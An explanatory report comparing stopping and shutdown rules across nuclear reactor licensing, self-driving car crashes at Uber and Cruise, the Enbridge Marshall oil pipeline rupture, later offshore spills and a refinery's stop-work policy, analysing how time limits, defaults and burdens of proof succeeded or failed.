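A needless trip halts production and strains equipment through sudden cooling and pressure changes. People can also make mistakes while resetting and restarting the equipment. Both Salem failures happened during startup. On 22 February the plant lost an electrical supply while switching between sources, a coolant pump stopped, and two relief valves opened.

Nuclear risk analysts treat even a spurious trip as the possible start of an accident, because reactor fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown and other equipment has to remove it. *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Johnson and Ma, 2023) counts spurious trips among its "initiating events" for this reason. Restarting can also take a long time. *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a log kept by NukeWorker, a website for nuclear workers, puts the average return to full power at about 11 days over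 the past five years. That average includes trips where something had broken, so a purely false one should usually take less time.

US reactors now trip far less often than they did in 1985. The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* reports more than 500 unplanned trips that year and about 50 across 104 reactors in fiscal year 2007. Johnson and Ma counted 46 initiating events in 2020, 42 in 2021 and 41 in 2022. These totals include both needless and necessary trips, so they don't show how much of the drop came from fewer needless ones.

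The Combustion Engineering record suggests that the industry reduced trips by making equipment more reliable rather than less sensitive, since component failures and common-cause failures also fell significantly between 1984 and 1998. Less sensitive equipment would have missed more breaches. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry*, published by the industry's trade association, NEI, says that fewer demands on safety systems and more reliable equipment cut the modelled risk at representative plants by a factor of three to seven. NEI has an interest in that conclusion, but it used the NRC's data and risk models.

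False trips can also lead people to weaken the protection. Operators who no longer trust the alarms may bypass the system, and designers may build in a delay.

### Uber's one-second delay

Uber's self-driving division built a one-second braking delay into its test cars because it feared that false alarms would make them brake or swerve violently. When the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for that second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The human operator was expected to take over if necessary, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

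On 18 March 2018 one of these cars, a modified Volvo, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The timeline in the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows that the sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was crossing the road. A controller who judges each low pressure reading on its own loses evidence in the same way.

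The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph. The car covered about 60 feet during the delay, which took up one of those 1.2 seconds.

The default at the end of the second was also badly chosen. The car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the impact. It therefore responded less strongly to a real hazard that was too close to avoid than to one farther away. The car was still going 39 mph just before it hit her.

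Uber was relying on the operator to intervene, but she had been looking down for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB gave her distraction by her phone as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. Uber's system had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking. In simulations that assumed ideal sensors, Volvo found that its system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph.

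Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing there a week later. When tests resumed in December 2018, each car had two operators, Volvo's braking stayed on, and Uber had removed the delay. The company reported no increase in false alarms, which is some evidence that the delay had been unnecessary. But the cars now drove at no more than 25 mph, and the result may not hold at the old maximum of 45 mph. In November 2019, Uber was still limiting its tests to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

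### The wrong safe state at Cruise

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from the investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The software had stopped reliably tracking the woman as a pedestrian, but it detected something in the lane, treated it as a possible person and braked. This was the right response to an unknown object, but it came too late. The car hit her at almost 19 mph, ran over her and stopped less than two seconds later.

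About a twentieth of a second later, it moved off again. The software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and it began pulling the car over to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". The car dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped because the software detected that a wheel was slipping, and might otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet. The manoeuvre was also pointless. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb but had not detected this.

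Koopman notes that a minimal risk condition is only a stable stop and, despite its name, is not guaranteed to carry the least risk. With a person under the car, the safe state was to stay still. Pulling over was in effect a restart, and the software did not require the car to rule out a trapped person before restarting. Koopman argues that the car should have located every vulnerable road user before moving, and should have waited briefly for help. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over.

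Staying put can also cause problems. Cruise cars had previously blocked streets and obstructed emergency crews, and Koopman suggests that criticism of those incidents may have influenced the design. If so, the problems caused by needless stops had shaped both when the cars stopped and what they did afterwards.

Cruise kept its other cars on the road after the crash, which its chief executive called an "extremely rare event". On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. According to Cruise, the department's reasons included the company's failure to disclose the dragging at their meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise then halted its driverless service. The chief executive and ten other employees involved in briefing regulators left, and the company cut 24 percent of its workforce. It also recalled 950 cars. Cruise's description of the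 defect, quoted by the federal road safety regulator NHTSA, was that a car might try to pull over after some collisions "instead of remaining stationary".

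## Nuclear rules: fixed limits, fixed times and no "unknown" status

Automatic trips deal with faults that sensors can measure and need a response within seconds. Other signs of trouble at a reactor are slower and harder to interpret, such as slightly more water than usual in a drain. For many of these, a US reactor's licence gives the operators a fixed number of hours to resolve the problem and requires them to shut the reactor down if they don't.

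### Safety limits and limiting conditions

The time limits are in the plant's technical specifications, which are part of its licence. The Code of Federal Regulations requires these specifications to include safety limits and "limiting conditions for operation". A limiting condition is the lowest level of equipment performance that safe operation requires. An operator who can't meet one must shut the reactor down or follow a remedy that the specifications permit. The rule that only the regulator can authorise a restart applies to safety limits but not to limiting conditions.

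The NRC publishes model specifications for common reactor designs. One of them, *Standard Technical Specifications, Westinghouse Plants* (2021), gives 2,735 pounds per square inch as a typical safety limit for coolant pressure. If the pressure exceeds that limit while the reactor is running, operators have one hour to bring it back down and reach hot standby, in which the nuclear reaction has stopped but the coolant is still at about 350°F or more. Limiting conditions usually allow more time. In one example, operators have seven days to repair a failed pump and, if they don't, six more hours to reach hot standby.

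The seven-day limit does not restart when something else breaks. Suppose a second pump fails five days after the first, and the operators repair the first two hours later. They must repair the second within eight days of the first failure, whereas a new seven-day period would give them until day 12. Without this rule, a plant could run indefinitely with one pump or another broken.

### Why an unexplained leak gets a stricter limit

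A Westinghouse reactor circulates water through its core at high pressure, and some of it always escapes through seals and valves. The model specifications set a different limit for each source of leakage.

| Source of the leak | Limit | Time to correct it before shutdown is due |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in the wall of a pipe, vessel or other component | No leakage | 4 hours to isolate it |
| Unidentified | 1 gallon a minute | 4 hours |
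| Identified | 10 gallons a minute | 4 hours |
| Through any one steam generator into the separate steam circuit | 150 gallons a day | None |

If the operators miss a four-hour deadline, they must reach hot standby within six hours after the deadline and hot shutdown, with the coolant between about 200 and 350°F, within 12 hours after it. The control rods can stop the nuclear reaction in a few seconds, so the six hours leave time to reduce power gradually.

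An unidentified leak gets a tenth of the allowance for an identified leak because it could come from a crack in a pipe, for which the limit is zero. A worn pump seal may only need a drain to catch the water, but a crack can grow until the pipe breaks. The limit therefore restricts how large a leak can become before operators know its source. The Technical Specifications Task Force's *Revise Reactor Coolant Leakage Requirements* (2019), an industry proposal to amend the rule, gives a related reason for separating identified from unidentified leakage. Some leakage is normal, and operators try to locate it and keep it out of the containment building's air so that it doesn't hide an unexpected leak.

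The definitions put the burden of proof on the operators, since any leak that doesn't qualify as identified counts as unidentified. To classify a leak as identified, operators must know where it is and that it does not interfere with detecting other leaks, unless a collection system captures the water or the water passes through a steam generator. This resembles the "ruled out" wording in the pipeline example. It also gives operators a reason to trace leaks, because the limit is ten times higher for a leak traced to a harmless source.

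Operators can't avoid the limit by failing to measure the leak. The Code of Federal Regulations requires a limiting condition for the instruments that detect serious deterioration of the coolant boundary. Under the NRC model, if all the required leak monitors fail, operators have one hour to begin the shutdown process and seven hours in total to reach hot standby, even if nothing suggests a leak. If only some fail, operators have seven to 30 days to restore enough monitoring and usually must take extra measurements in the meantime.

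### An unidentified leak, hour by hour

Suppose unidentified leakage at a plant using the Westinghouse model rises from 0.3 to 1.2 gallons a minute. The operators calculate this rate with a water balance, which compares how much water should be in the system with how much is there.

| Time | What the operators know | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 08:00 | A routine water balance shows 0.3 gallons a minute | Nothing, because the leak is within the limit |
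| 14:00 | A monitor shows more water collecting in the containment drain, so they start another balance | No deadline yet |
| 16:00 | The result is 1.2 gallons a minute, and the senior operator determines that it exceeds the limit | The four hours begin |
| 20:00 | The rate is unchanged and nobody has found the source | The six-hour and 12-hour periods begin |
| Tuesday 02:00 | Still unknown | The reactor must be in hot standby |
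| 08:00 | Still unknown | The reactor must be in hot shutdown |

The operators can meet the limit without stopping the leak. If they trace 0.5 gallons a minute to a valve and show that this leak doesn't interfere with the monitors, only 0.7 remains unidentified and the plant can keep running. If they trace all of it to a pump seal, the limit becomes 10 gallons a minute. If they repair the leak at 23:00, after the shutdown has begun, they can abandon the shutdown.

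They might instead find at 19:00 that the water is coming from a cracked pipe. On a literal reading, this starts a new four-hour period to isolate the crack. If the crack explains the whole leak and doesn't interfere with the monitors, the leak is no longer unidentified, so the earlier deadline no longer applies. Hot standby would then be due at 05:00 instead of 02:00, even though the operators had learned the problem was worse. The NRC model does require plants to have controls against extending deadlines by moving from one condition to another, although its example concerns failed equipment.

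A larger weakness is that the four hours start only when the senior operator determines that the plant has exceeded the limit. In this example, that was two hours after the first sign. The federal pipeline rule has the same weakness. Under the model, plants must do a water balance only once every 72 hours, or 90 with a permitted extension, although those with an approved programme can set their own interval. If the monitors missed the increase, the leak could exceed the limit for more than three days before anyone calculated the rate.

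The limit also doesn't depend on how fast a leak is growing. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 gallons a minute in a day doesn't trigger it, though a running score of the kind used to detect small changes would respond to that rise. Above the limit, unidentified leaks of 1.2 and 9 gallons a minute get the same four hours. Leaks can also do serious damage while staying below the limit, as one did at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.

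### How the rule for cracks changed

The earlier model specifications prohibited leakage through a "nonisolable" fault in a component wall. If such leakage occurred, a pressurised water reactor had to reach hot standby within six hours. But the specifications didn't define "nonisolable". According to the Technical Specifications Task Force, the industry and the NRC had discussed whether it meant that operators could isolate the fault, that they had tried and failed, or that they had to isolate it. They also disagreed about what counted as isolation. The industry accepted the small amount of leakage that normally gets past a closed valve, while the NRC wanted none.

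The Task Force proposed deleting the word, so that any leak through a component wall would count, and requiring operators to start isolating the leak "immediately". The 2021 model also drops the word, but gives operators four hours to finish isolating the leak. The new rule is clearer than the old one and covers more faults, but operators who try and fail to isolate a cracked pipe may now take up to ten hours to reach hot standby instead of six.

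The model isn't binding in itself, and an operator has to follow the specifications in its own plant's licence. One older set published by the NRC has the same 1-gallon limit for unidentified leakage but allows 24 hours for the shutdown, counted from detection. Once the NRC has approved the Task Force's changes, plants can adopt them by amending their licences. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that contested amendments of this kind qualify for the NRC's fastest hearing process in proceedings announced from 3 December 2026.

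Larger changes may follow. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a 553-page proposal, issued in July 2026, to revise the NRC's reactor rules, including the part that covers technical specifications. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the proposal would remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". The agency aimed to have its commissioners review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

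### Operable or inoperable

Operators can compare a leak's rate with a limit, but many other limiting conditions depend on whether equipment would work in an accident, which is harder to establish while the plant is running normally. Under the NRC's *Operability Determinations* (2019), a manual chapter for its inspectors, equipment that the specifications require is either operable or inoperable, and "there is no indeterminate state of operability". The NRC's index of the manual still lists this version.

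The senior operator on shift decides whether equipment is operable, even if engineers prepare the analysis. If the operator declares it inoperable, the time limit for repairs begins. The operator can't put a doubtful pump into a third category, such as "under investigation", and run the plant without a deadline.

However, the default favours continued operation while the question is open. Once the senior operator has declared equipment operable, the NRC presumes it stays operable until there is an apparent problem that would substantively affect its ability to do its job. A question, a concern or the discovery of a defect is not enough to end the presumption. Even when the presumption ends, the equipment isn't automatically inoperable, but the plant must provide a further reason for relying on it.

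Suppose the bearing of an emergency diesel generator runs hotter than usual during a test. The senior operator may conclude that the presumption still holds. In the NRC's version of this example, an inspector could challenge that decision by pointing to a rising trend the operator missed, or to a temperature limit in the manufacturer's manual that is lower than the alarm setting. The challenge must rest on credible technical evidence that is new or different from what the plant has already assessed. An inspector's doubt alone does not change the generator's status.

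The chapter also sets no limit in hours for making the decision. Operators must assess a problem "without undue delay" and decide promptly once they have the information that could change the outcome. A 2014 revision had limited the time to what was needed to understand the extent of the problem, and ruled out a long delay to finish investigating its cause.

### Does "reasonable" hide the doubt?

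The standard of evidence for operability is "reasonable assurance". The NRC's *Operability Determinations & Functionality Assessments for Conditions Adverse to Quality or Safety* (2015) defined the term "reasonable expectation" instead, and the NRC still accepts its use by plants. The NRC's current chapter calls for a "high degree of confidence" but not certainty. Equipment can remain operable even after its chance of failure has increased, as long as the increase hasn't eroded confidence in the reasonable assurance. This test is close to circular and specifies no probability, so two senior operators who both thought a generator had a 90 percent chance of starting could defend opposite decisions.

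In a 1991 letter to reactor operators, the NRC acknowledged that its own staff had applied the earlier guidance in different ways, and attributed this to the complexity of the decisions.

The rules leave much less room for judgement where there is a measurement. If a pump's test results fall in the range that requires action, the operators must declare it inoperable as soon as they recognise this. They can't first recalibrate the instruments and repeat the test, although they may stop a test if an instrument is obviously malfunctioning. If the readings are strange and the cause isn't clear, the operators must attribute the readings to the pump. They must also find out why a pump failed, rather than just repeating the test until it passes. These rules stop operators from explaining away a bad result, which a general standard of reasonableness might allow.

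The NRC also bars operators from using the probability of an accident to decide whether equipment is operable. They must assume the accident happens and ask whether the equipment would do its job. Otherwise, a plant could call a broken emergency pump operable because the emergency was unlikely. The low probability of an accident is instead a reason to allow time for repairs.

The two-way choice therefore removes doubt from the equipment's official status but not from the decision behind it. The choice is still useful because it makes one person responsible for an answer that others can challenge. A formal determination must include enough detail for another specialist to understand it. But if the operator decides that a problem is too minor to need one, which may be the most important decision to challenge, the plant may not formally document its reasons, and the inspector has to ask for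 them.

### Permission to keep running

Plants can get more time in two main ways. The first is a risk-informed completion time, which a plant calculates with a model of how likely its remaining equipment is to prevent an accident. In an example from the NRC model specifications, a plant with an approved programme can extend a seven-day repair period to as much as 30 days. The leakage rule does not allow risk-informed completion times.

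The plant must repeat the calculation when its condition changes. Suppose one part of a safety system fails and the calculation allows 20 days for the repair. On day 12 another component breaks unexpectedly, and the operators have 12 hours to recalculate. If the new limit is ten days from the first failure, it has already passed, and they must bring the plant to hot standby within six hours. A recalculated limit fits the changing risk better than a fixed one, but it depends on a model that few people outside the plant can check quickly.

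The second way is enforcement discretion, in which the NRC agrees not to enforce a licence requirement for a limited time, usually by issuing a notice of enforcement discretion. Under the NRC's inspection guidance, this is for unexpected and temporary problems where compliance would do harm or bring no safety benefit. For example, compliance might require a shutdown without a corresponding benefit to health and safety, or a test unsuited to the plant's condition. A plant that has time to apply for a licence amendment should do that instead. Separate provisions cover certain emergencies.

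Both exceptions reflect the argument that shutting down can be riskier than continuing to run. If the equipment that removes the reactor's remaining heat has failed, shutting down may increase the danger. The NRC's guidance also covers shutdowns that could make a weakened electricity grid worse during severe weather, a pandemic or a terrorist attack. Losing the grid would endanger people who need electricity and could leave the plant relying on its own emergency generators.

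The Technical Specifications Task Force applied the argument to leaks, calling shutdown one of the "higher risk actions" that the old rule could force on operators. It gave no figures. The argument is weaker for a leak than for a failed cooling pump, because a running reactor maintains the pressure that drives the leak, and operators can reduce that pressure once they cool the reactor down.

Outside an emergency, an operator who thinks a shutdown would be more dangerous can't keep the reactor running on that judgment alone. The operator must already have an approved method for calculating a longer time limit, or get the NRC's agreement before the deadline. Otherwise, the operator must shut the reactor down.

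## Pipeline rules: a time limit on diagnosis, and what operators did

The operators of a leaking reactor have hours to find the source. A broken oil pipeline can lose thousands of gallons a minute if the pumps stay on, so the Canadian pipeline company Enbridge gave its controllers ten minutes to resolve an abnormal reading before they had to stop the line. This rule was in force in July 2010, when an Enbridge pipeline ruptured at Marshall, Michigan. The controllers took more than 17 hours to discover the rupture, and restarted the pumps twice before then.

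### Why a rupture can look like a bubble

If the pressure at some point in an oil pipeline falls low enough, part of the oil turns to vapour and leaves a gap in the liquid, which the industry calls column separation. It is common at high points, where the pressure is lowest, and when pumps start or stop. Controllers close the gap by raising the pressure, either by pumping harder upstream or closing a valve downstream.

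A rupture produces similar readings, because the pressure falls and less oil comes out of the line than goes in. NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) explains that any large loss of oil leaves a void, which leak detection software will show as column separation. Column separation is therefore not evidence against a rupture. Operators can close a harmless gap by pumping harder, but if the pipe has ruptured, they need to stop pumping to limit the spill.

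Enbridge's software calculated the expected flow and pressure in each section of pipe and sounded an alarm when meter readings differed too much from those values. The calculation assumed that the pipe was full of liquid, so Enbridge treated the software as unreliable whenever there was column separation, a gap in the liquid. Once staff suspected such a gap, they had a reason to disregard the alarm.

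Other evidence could still help controllers tell column separation from a leak. Column separation is less likely on flat ground. The gap it creates also has a limited volume, so if controllers pump in more than enough oil to fill it and the pressure still doesn't return, the oil is probably leaking out.

### Where the ten minutes came from

In March 1991 another Enbridge line ruptured, at Grand Rapids, Minnesota, and spilled 1.7 million gallons. The controllers blamed column separation and faulty instruments and kept pumping for more than an hour. Enbridge then changed its manual to require controllers to shut down and isolate the line if they saw abnormal readings "for which a reason cannot be established within a 10-minute period", and to keep it shut down until someone had verified or corrected the situation. The company believed that ten minutes of pumping into a ruptured line would release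 a controllable amount of oil.

This wording is weak because operators can satisfy it by giving a reason, such as column separation. The Grand Rapids controllers had two reasons, and if their colleagues had accepted either as established, the new rule would also have allowed them to keep pumping.

By 2010 the ten-minute limit appeared in several Enbridge procedures, with different conditions for running past it.

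| Procedure | What allowed the line to run past ten minutes |
|---|---|
| Suspected column separation | The gap had closed |
| Leak alarm | Staff had finished analysing the alarm and judged it false or temporary |
| One or two "leak triggers", such as a sudden pressure drop | Staff had ruled out a leak |

Three or more leak triggers required an immediate shutdown and emergency calls to field staff, with no time for diagnosis. Controllers also had to treat a leak as confirmed if the volumes entering and leaving the line differed by more than 10 percent.

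Only a change in the pipe could satisfy the column separation procedure. If the gap in the liquid stayed open, the controller had to stop the pumps and close the valves along the line, and the shift lead had to get field staff to check for a leak. If they found none, the on-call supervisor could permit a restart. The leak alarm procedure was much looser, because an analyst's opinion was enough to satisfy it and controllers could restart after a false alarm without anyone's approval.

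### Seventeen hours at Marshall

Enbridge staff in a control room in Edmonton, Alberta, operated Line 6B, a pipeline that runs from Griffith, Indiana, to Sarnia, Ontario. On 25 July 2010 they were carrying out a planned ten-hour shutdown. The pipe broke in the last minute of pumping, 0.6 miles beyond the Marshall pump station, when the controller expected the shutdown to change the readings.

| Time (Eastern) | What staff could see | What the procedures required | What staff did |
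|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July, 5:58 to 6:03 pm | Pressure at Marshall collapses, the pump station shuts itself down and a severe leak alarm sounds | Immediate shutdown and emergency calls to field staff, because there were three leak triggers | Completed the planned shutdown, blamed column separation and made no emergency calls |
| 26 July, 4:12 am | A leak alarm, eight minutes after the first restart | Shutdown by 4:22 unless the problem was resolved | Pumped until 5:03 |
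| About 5:00 am | Oil going in at 396,000 gallons an hour, with only 71,062 gallons delivered since the restart | Treat the leak as confirmed | Stopped the pumps but still assumed column separation |
| 6:35 am | The gap has not closed | A field check for a leak before any restart | The on-call supervisor approved a restart without one |
| 7:36 am | New leak alarms, 16 minutes after the second restart | Shutdown by 7:46 unless the problem was resolved | Pumped until 7:52 |
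| 10:16 am | Records show that the pressure collapsed during the previous evening's shutdown | A field check for a leak | A regional manager saw no need to walk the line and approved a third start |
| 11:17 am | A gas company worker reports oil in a creek | Isolate the line | Closed the valves at 11:18 |

Counting from the first alarm after each restart, the controllers exceeded the ten-minute limit by 41 minutes and then by six. These gaps look small next to 17 hours, but they did much of the damage. The spill came to 843,444 gallons, and the NTSB calculated that 81 percent of it entered the pipe during the two restarts, which lasted about an hour and a half in total. That is an average of roughly 7,500 gallons a minute. If the controllers had stopped at 4:22 and not restarted, they would have kept about 550,000 gallons, nearly two thirds of the spill, out of the broken pipe. (This assumes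 steady pumping, so it is only a rough figure.)

Stopping the pumps did not make the line fully safe either, because the closed valves still left a 75-mile stretch connected to the hole. Once staff knew where the oil was coming from, they could isolate a section of less than three miles.

The oil soaked a wetland and spread into the Kalamazoo River. Nobody died, but about 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, and the cleanup had cost more than $767 million by July 2012. That month PHMSA alleged 24 violations and proposed a penalty of nearly $3.7 million. Three of the alleged violations were for failing to stop the line when the alarms sounded, and 11 were for not following the control room's procedures.

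### Why the limit didn't hold

Column separation was the explanation the staff knew best. One analyst told investigators that it accounted for three of the five alarm calls in a typical shift, while most controllers had seen leaks mainly in simulator exercises. The NTSB called their assumption of column separation natural, and it was a natural starting point. But the analyst's figures covered the whole control room. On Line 6B, staff had attributed only three leak alarms to column separation in the previous year, none of them near Marshall, where the ground is nearly flat. The controllers had the elevation profiles and alarm history on their system but didn't check them first.

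They also took the lack of phone calls as evidence that the pipe was intact. The regional manager doubted that it had ruptured because "We haven't had any phone calls." A resident had called 911 about a strong smell at 9:25 the previous evening, and seven more calls followed. Firefighters had searched for natural gas with an instrument that probably couldn't detect the oil except at very close range. They found nothing, and the dispatcher told later callers that the fire department had already investigated. Nobody passed the reports to Enbridge, and Enbridge didn't ask whether there had been any.

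The company had one report from the ground, from an electrician who walked around the Marshall station that morning and found no oil (NTSB, *Control Room and Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA) Group Chairman Factual*, 2012). The hole was more than half a mile away, so finding no oil at the station was weak evidence that the pipe was intact.

### "Just call it a false alarm"

At 6:35 am, a shift lead, the on-call supervisor and the night analyst discussed whether to restart. The supervisor said they could either consider it a leak or try again. When the supervisor asked what to call the alarm, the analyst replied, "just call it a false alarm."

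The analysts' own flowchart required them, when there was vapour in the line, to report that the software was showing column separation and was unreliable, and to leave the decision about starting to the controller. It did not use the words "valid" and "false". But the control room's procedure permitted a restart when an alarm was "false", so uncertainty about the alarm was treated as a finding that there was no leak.

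The group also treated the restart as a way to learn more. This was dangerous because, if the pipe had broken, restarting would pump more oil through the hole. It was also largely unnecessary, because the first restart had already provided most of the answer. By the staff's own estimates, they had pumped in about 423,000 gallons, the line had delivered 71,000, and refilling it should have taken about 167,000, which left some 185,000 gallons unaccounted for. The shift lead remarked that they had either packed the oil into the line somewhere "or else put it on the ground".

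Suppose keeping the line shut until a crew had walked it would have cost $5 million, and restarting a broken line would have added $200 million to the damage. By the break-even formula, a 2.4 percent chance of a rupture would then have been enough to justify keeping it shut. With 185,000 gallons missing, a lower estimate would have been hard to defend.

### New starts, other people's judgement and shift changes

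During the first restart, staff also used a draft procedure that Enbridge had sent out for review in May. Under the draft, controllers calculated how long they would need to fill a known gap, and the ten minutes began only after that time had passed. A shift lead estimated 20 minutes. When the pressure still hadn't returned, the staff stopped the pumps and found new reasons for the failure: one pump station was out of use for an inspection, there was a hill to overcome, and they needed more power upstream. The ten minutes then started over with the second restart.

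A reactor's repair deadline does not restart when a second component fails, so that it can't be extended in this way. One Enbridge controller told investigators that staff had become used to exceeding the limit. Yet managers were relying on the limit, because Enbridge's calculation of the worst possible spill assumed that the control room would recognise a problem and close the valves within eight minutes.

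The controllers had the authority to stop the line for safety reasons without asking anyone, and at least two people suspected a leak. During the first restart, the controller said that either the line had drained "or else I'm leaking. One of the two." The operator at the Sarnia terminal, who could see how little oil was arriving, raised the possibility of a leak with the shift leads and the analyst, who dismissed it.

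Enbridge had chosen its shift leads partly for their leadership skills and did not regularly test their technical knowledge, but the night controller assumed the leads knew at least as much about the system as controllers did. The on-call supervisor deferred to the analyst, who later told investigators that it was the controller's job to decide from the pressures whether there was a leak. In effect, nobody had taken responsibility for ruling one out. The NTSB compared this to a 1990 runway collision in Detroit, in which a captain just back from a long absence deferred to the first officer, who guided the plane onto an active runway.

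The change of shift on the first evening made things worse. Enbridge required staff to pass on certain information but not to write it down. The night controller and a shift lead said nobody had told them about the earlier alarms, so they saw the morning's alarms as a problem with starting the line.

The next shift change helped because the new staff found the strongest evidence within about two hours of arriving. The day controller looked back through the records, saw the pressure collapse at Marshall and told a shift lead, who asked the regional manager about sending someone to walk the line. The new staff might still have restarted the line if the gas company worker hadn't called.

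### What Enbridge changed

Enbridge re-emphasised the ten-minute rule after the accident and prohibited staff from overriding approved procedures. It gave controllers two simulated emergencies a year instead of one and added technical specialists to the control room. It also stopped analysts from suggesting how to respond to an alarm and limited them to saying whether it was valid.

The National Energy Board (2013), then Canada's pipeline regulator, inspected Enbridge's control room in August and September 2012. Enbridge had made confirmed column separation a leak trigger and still required a shutdown after three triggers. The new trigger looks like the most useful change because the preferred harmless explanation for an alarm now counted towards stopping the line, although staff still had to confirm the column separation first. Analysts also had to finish assessing an alarm within ten minutes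 to comply with the shutdown rule.

Controllers now had to fill in and sign a form at each shift change. The inspectors sampled these forms and found that everyone had signed, but some had not ticked off all the documents they were supposed to review. Some of the new leak detection procedures were also in use before management had approved them, which is a concern because a draft procedure played a part at Marshall.

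Two other Enbridge pipelines had large leaks after Marshall, and the National Energy Board reported that the control room detected both in an acceptable time and shut the lines down immediately. These two cases are encouraging but limited evidence of improvement. The regulator still wanted Enbridge to distinguish leaks from column separation faster, and to have separate procedures for sudden ruptures and gradual leaks.

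### Would the 2022 rule have helped?

PHMSA's 2022 rule gives a company 30 minutes to close the valves after it identifies a rupture. Enbridge learned of the Marshall rupture at 11:17 am and closed the valves a minute later, so it would have met that deadline even though the pipe had ruptured more than 17 hours earlier.

The rule does impose duties before that point. The pressure collapse at 5:58 pm would probably have counted as a "notification of potential rupture", which would have required Enbridge to call the emergency services. Enbridge could have argued, however, that some loss of pressure was expected during a planned shutdown.

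The call might have mattered more than the valve deadline. When the first resident reported a smell three and a half hours later, the dispatcher would have known that an oil pipeline in the area might have broken. The NTSB concluded that if firefighters had found the rupture and called Enbridge, the restarts might not have happened.

The weak point is the requirement to identify a rupture "as soon as practicable". An inspector can use it to criticise a slow diagnosis afterwards, but the Marshall staff could have believed they were working as fast as practicable on a difficult case of column separation. Enbridge's own rule was stricter on this point because it limited the time allowed for diagnosis, as OpenAI's 30-minute rule does.

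A federal limit of ten minutes, or even an hour, would have given PHMSA a clear violation to act on. The rule would still have needed to define "ruled out" so that an analyst's label wasn't enough, and to require someone to inspect the pipe before a restart.

### Two later spills

Controllers were often slow to recognise leaks before Marshall. In a 2005 study of 13 accidents on hazardous liquid pipelines, the NTSB found that controllers had been late to recognise the leak in ten, and concluded that leak detection technology would help them respond faster. At Marshall, the software sounded an alarm within five minutes of the rupture, so the delay came from how people responded to the alarm.

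The same thing happened off Huntington Beach, California, in 2021, on a pipeline owned by a subsidiary of Amplify Energy. The NTSB (2023) traced the leak to ships' anchors that had struck the pipeline eight months earlier. The company's rule was stricter than Enbridge's and allowed no time for diagnosis. According to an NTSB statement quoted in Transport Topics' *NTSB Calls for California Shipping Fix After 2021 Oil Spill*, company procedures called for controllers to shut down and isolate the line at the first leak alarm, but they did so after eight alarms.

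NTSB's *Anchor Strike of Underwater Pipeline and Eventual Crude Oil Release* reports that the first alarm came at 4:10 pm on 1 October. Over the next 13 hours, the controllers shut the line down and restarted it seven times while they looked for the cause. They shut it down at 6:04 the next morning, almost 14 hours after the first alarm. The staff initially assumed the alarms were false, and Courthouse News reports that crew members told investigators they had not been trained on the leak detection system. The NTSB said following the procedure at the first alarm would have significantly reduced the spill.

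These controllers stopped the line repeatedly. The problem, as at Marshall, was that they could restart it without establishing that the pipe was sound. Removing the time for diagnosis made little difference, because they diagnosed the problem by restarting. A rule that covers only when to stop can still permit this, even if it allows no delay in stopping.

On 15 November 2023 an underwater pipeline in the Main Pass Oil Gathering system, in the Gulf southeast of Venice, Louisiana, released about 1.1 million gallons of oil, more than the Marshall pipeline had. NTSB's *Third Coast Infrastructure LLC Crude Oil Release* puts the start of the release at about 7 pm. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *NTSB says company failed to shut down oil pipeline* (2025), a controller noticed pressure changes about 45 minutes after starting work at 6 pm, but the company took nearly 13 hours to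 shut the line down. The NTSB said faster action in the control room could have made the spill much smaller.

The NTSB estimated the damage at $30 million, as Insurance Journal (2025) reports. That is about 4 percent of what the Marshall cleanup had cost by 2012, even though the Marshall spill was smaller. One figure is for damage and the other for cleanup, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the harm from a missed breach depends heavily on where the oil goes. At Marshall it sank into a riverbed, and Enbridge had to dredge it out. A company that sets its time limit by the potential harm might therefore allow less time on a line beside a river than on one far out at sea.

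S&P Global reports that in January 2026 PHMSA proposed a $9.6 million penalty for the Main Pass spill, the largest it had ever proposed in a pipeline safety case.

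## When stopping is left to judgement: the Richmond refinery and the Titan submersible

The controllers at Marshall broke a rule for stopping, but Chevron's oil refinery in Richmond, California, had no rule for deciding when a leak required a shutdown. It relied on stop-work authority, a policy that lets anyone on site halt work that looks unsafe. On 6 August 2012, staff investigated a leaking pipe for more than two and a half hours while hot oil kept flowing through it, and then the pipe burst.

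### What stop-work authority leaves open

Under Chevron's policy, anyone who saw an unsafe condition had the authority and the responsibility to stop the work, tell others and have the problem corrected before work resumed. The policy made clear who could stop work, which many rules don't. But it didn't specify a signal for stopping, a standard of evidence or a time limit, and work continued by default until somebody objected. Two people could look at the same leak, reach opposite conclusions and both comply. If the policy had specified a signal, they would only have had to agree on whether it had appeared.

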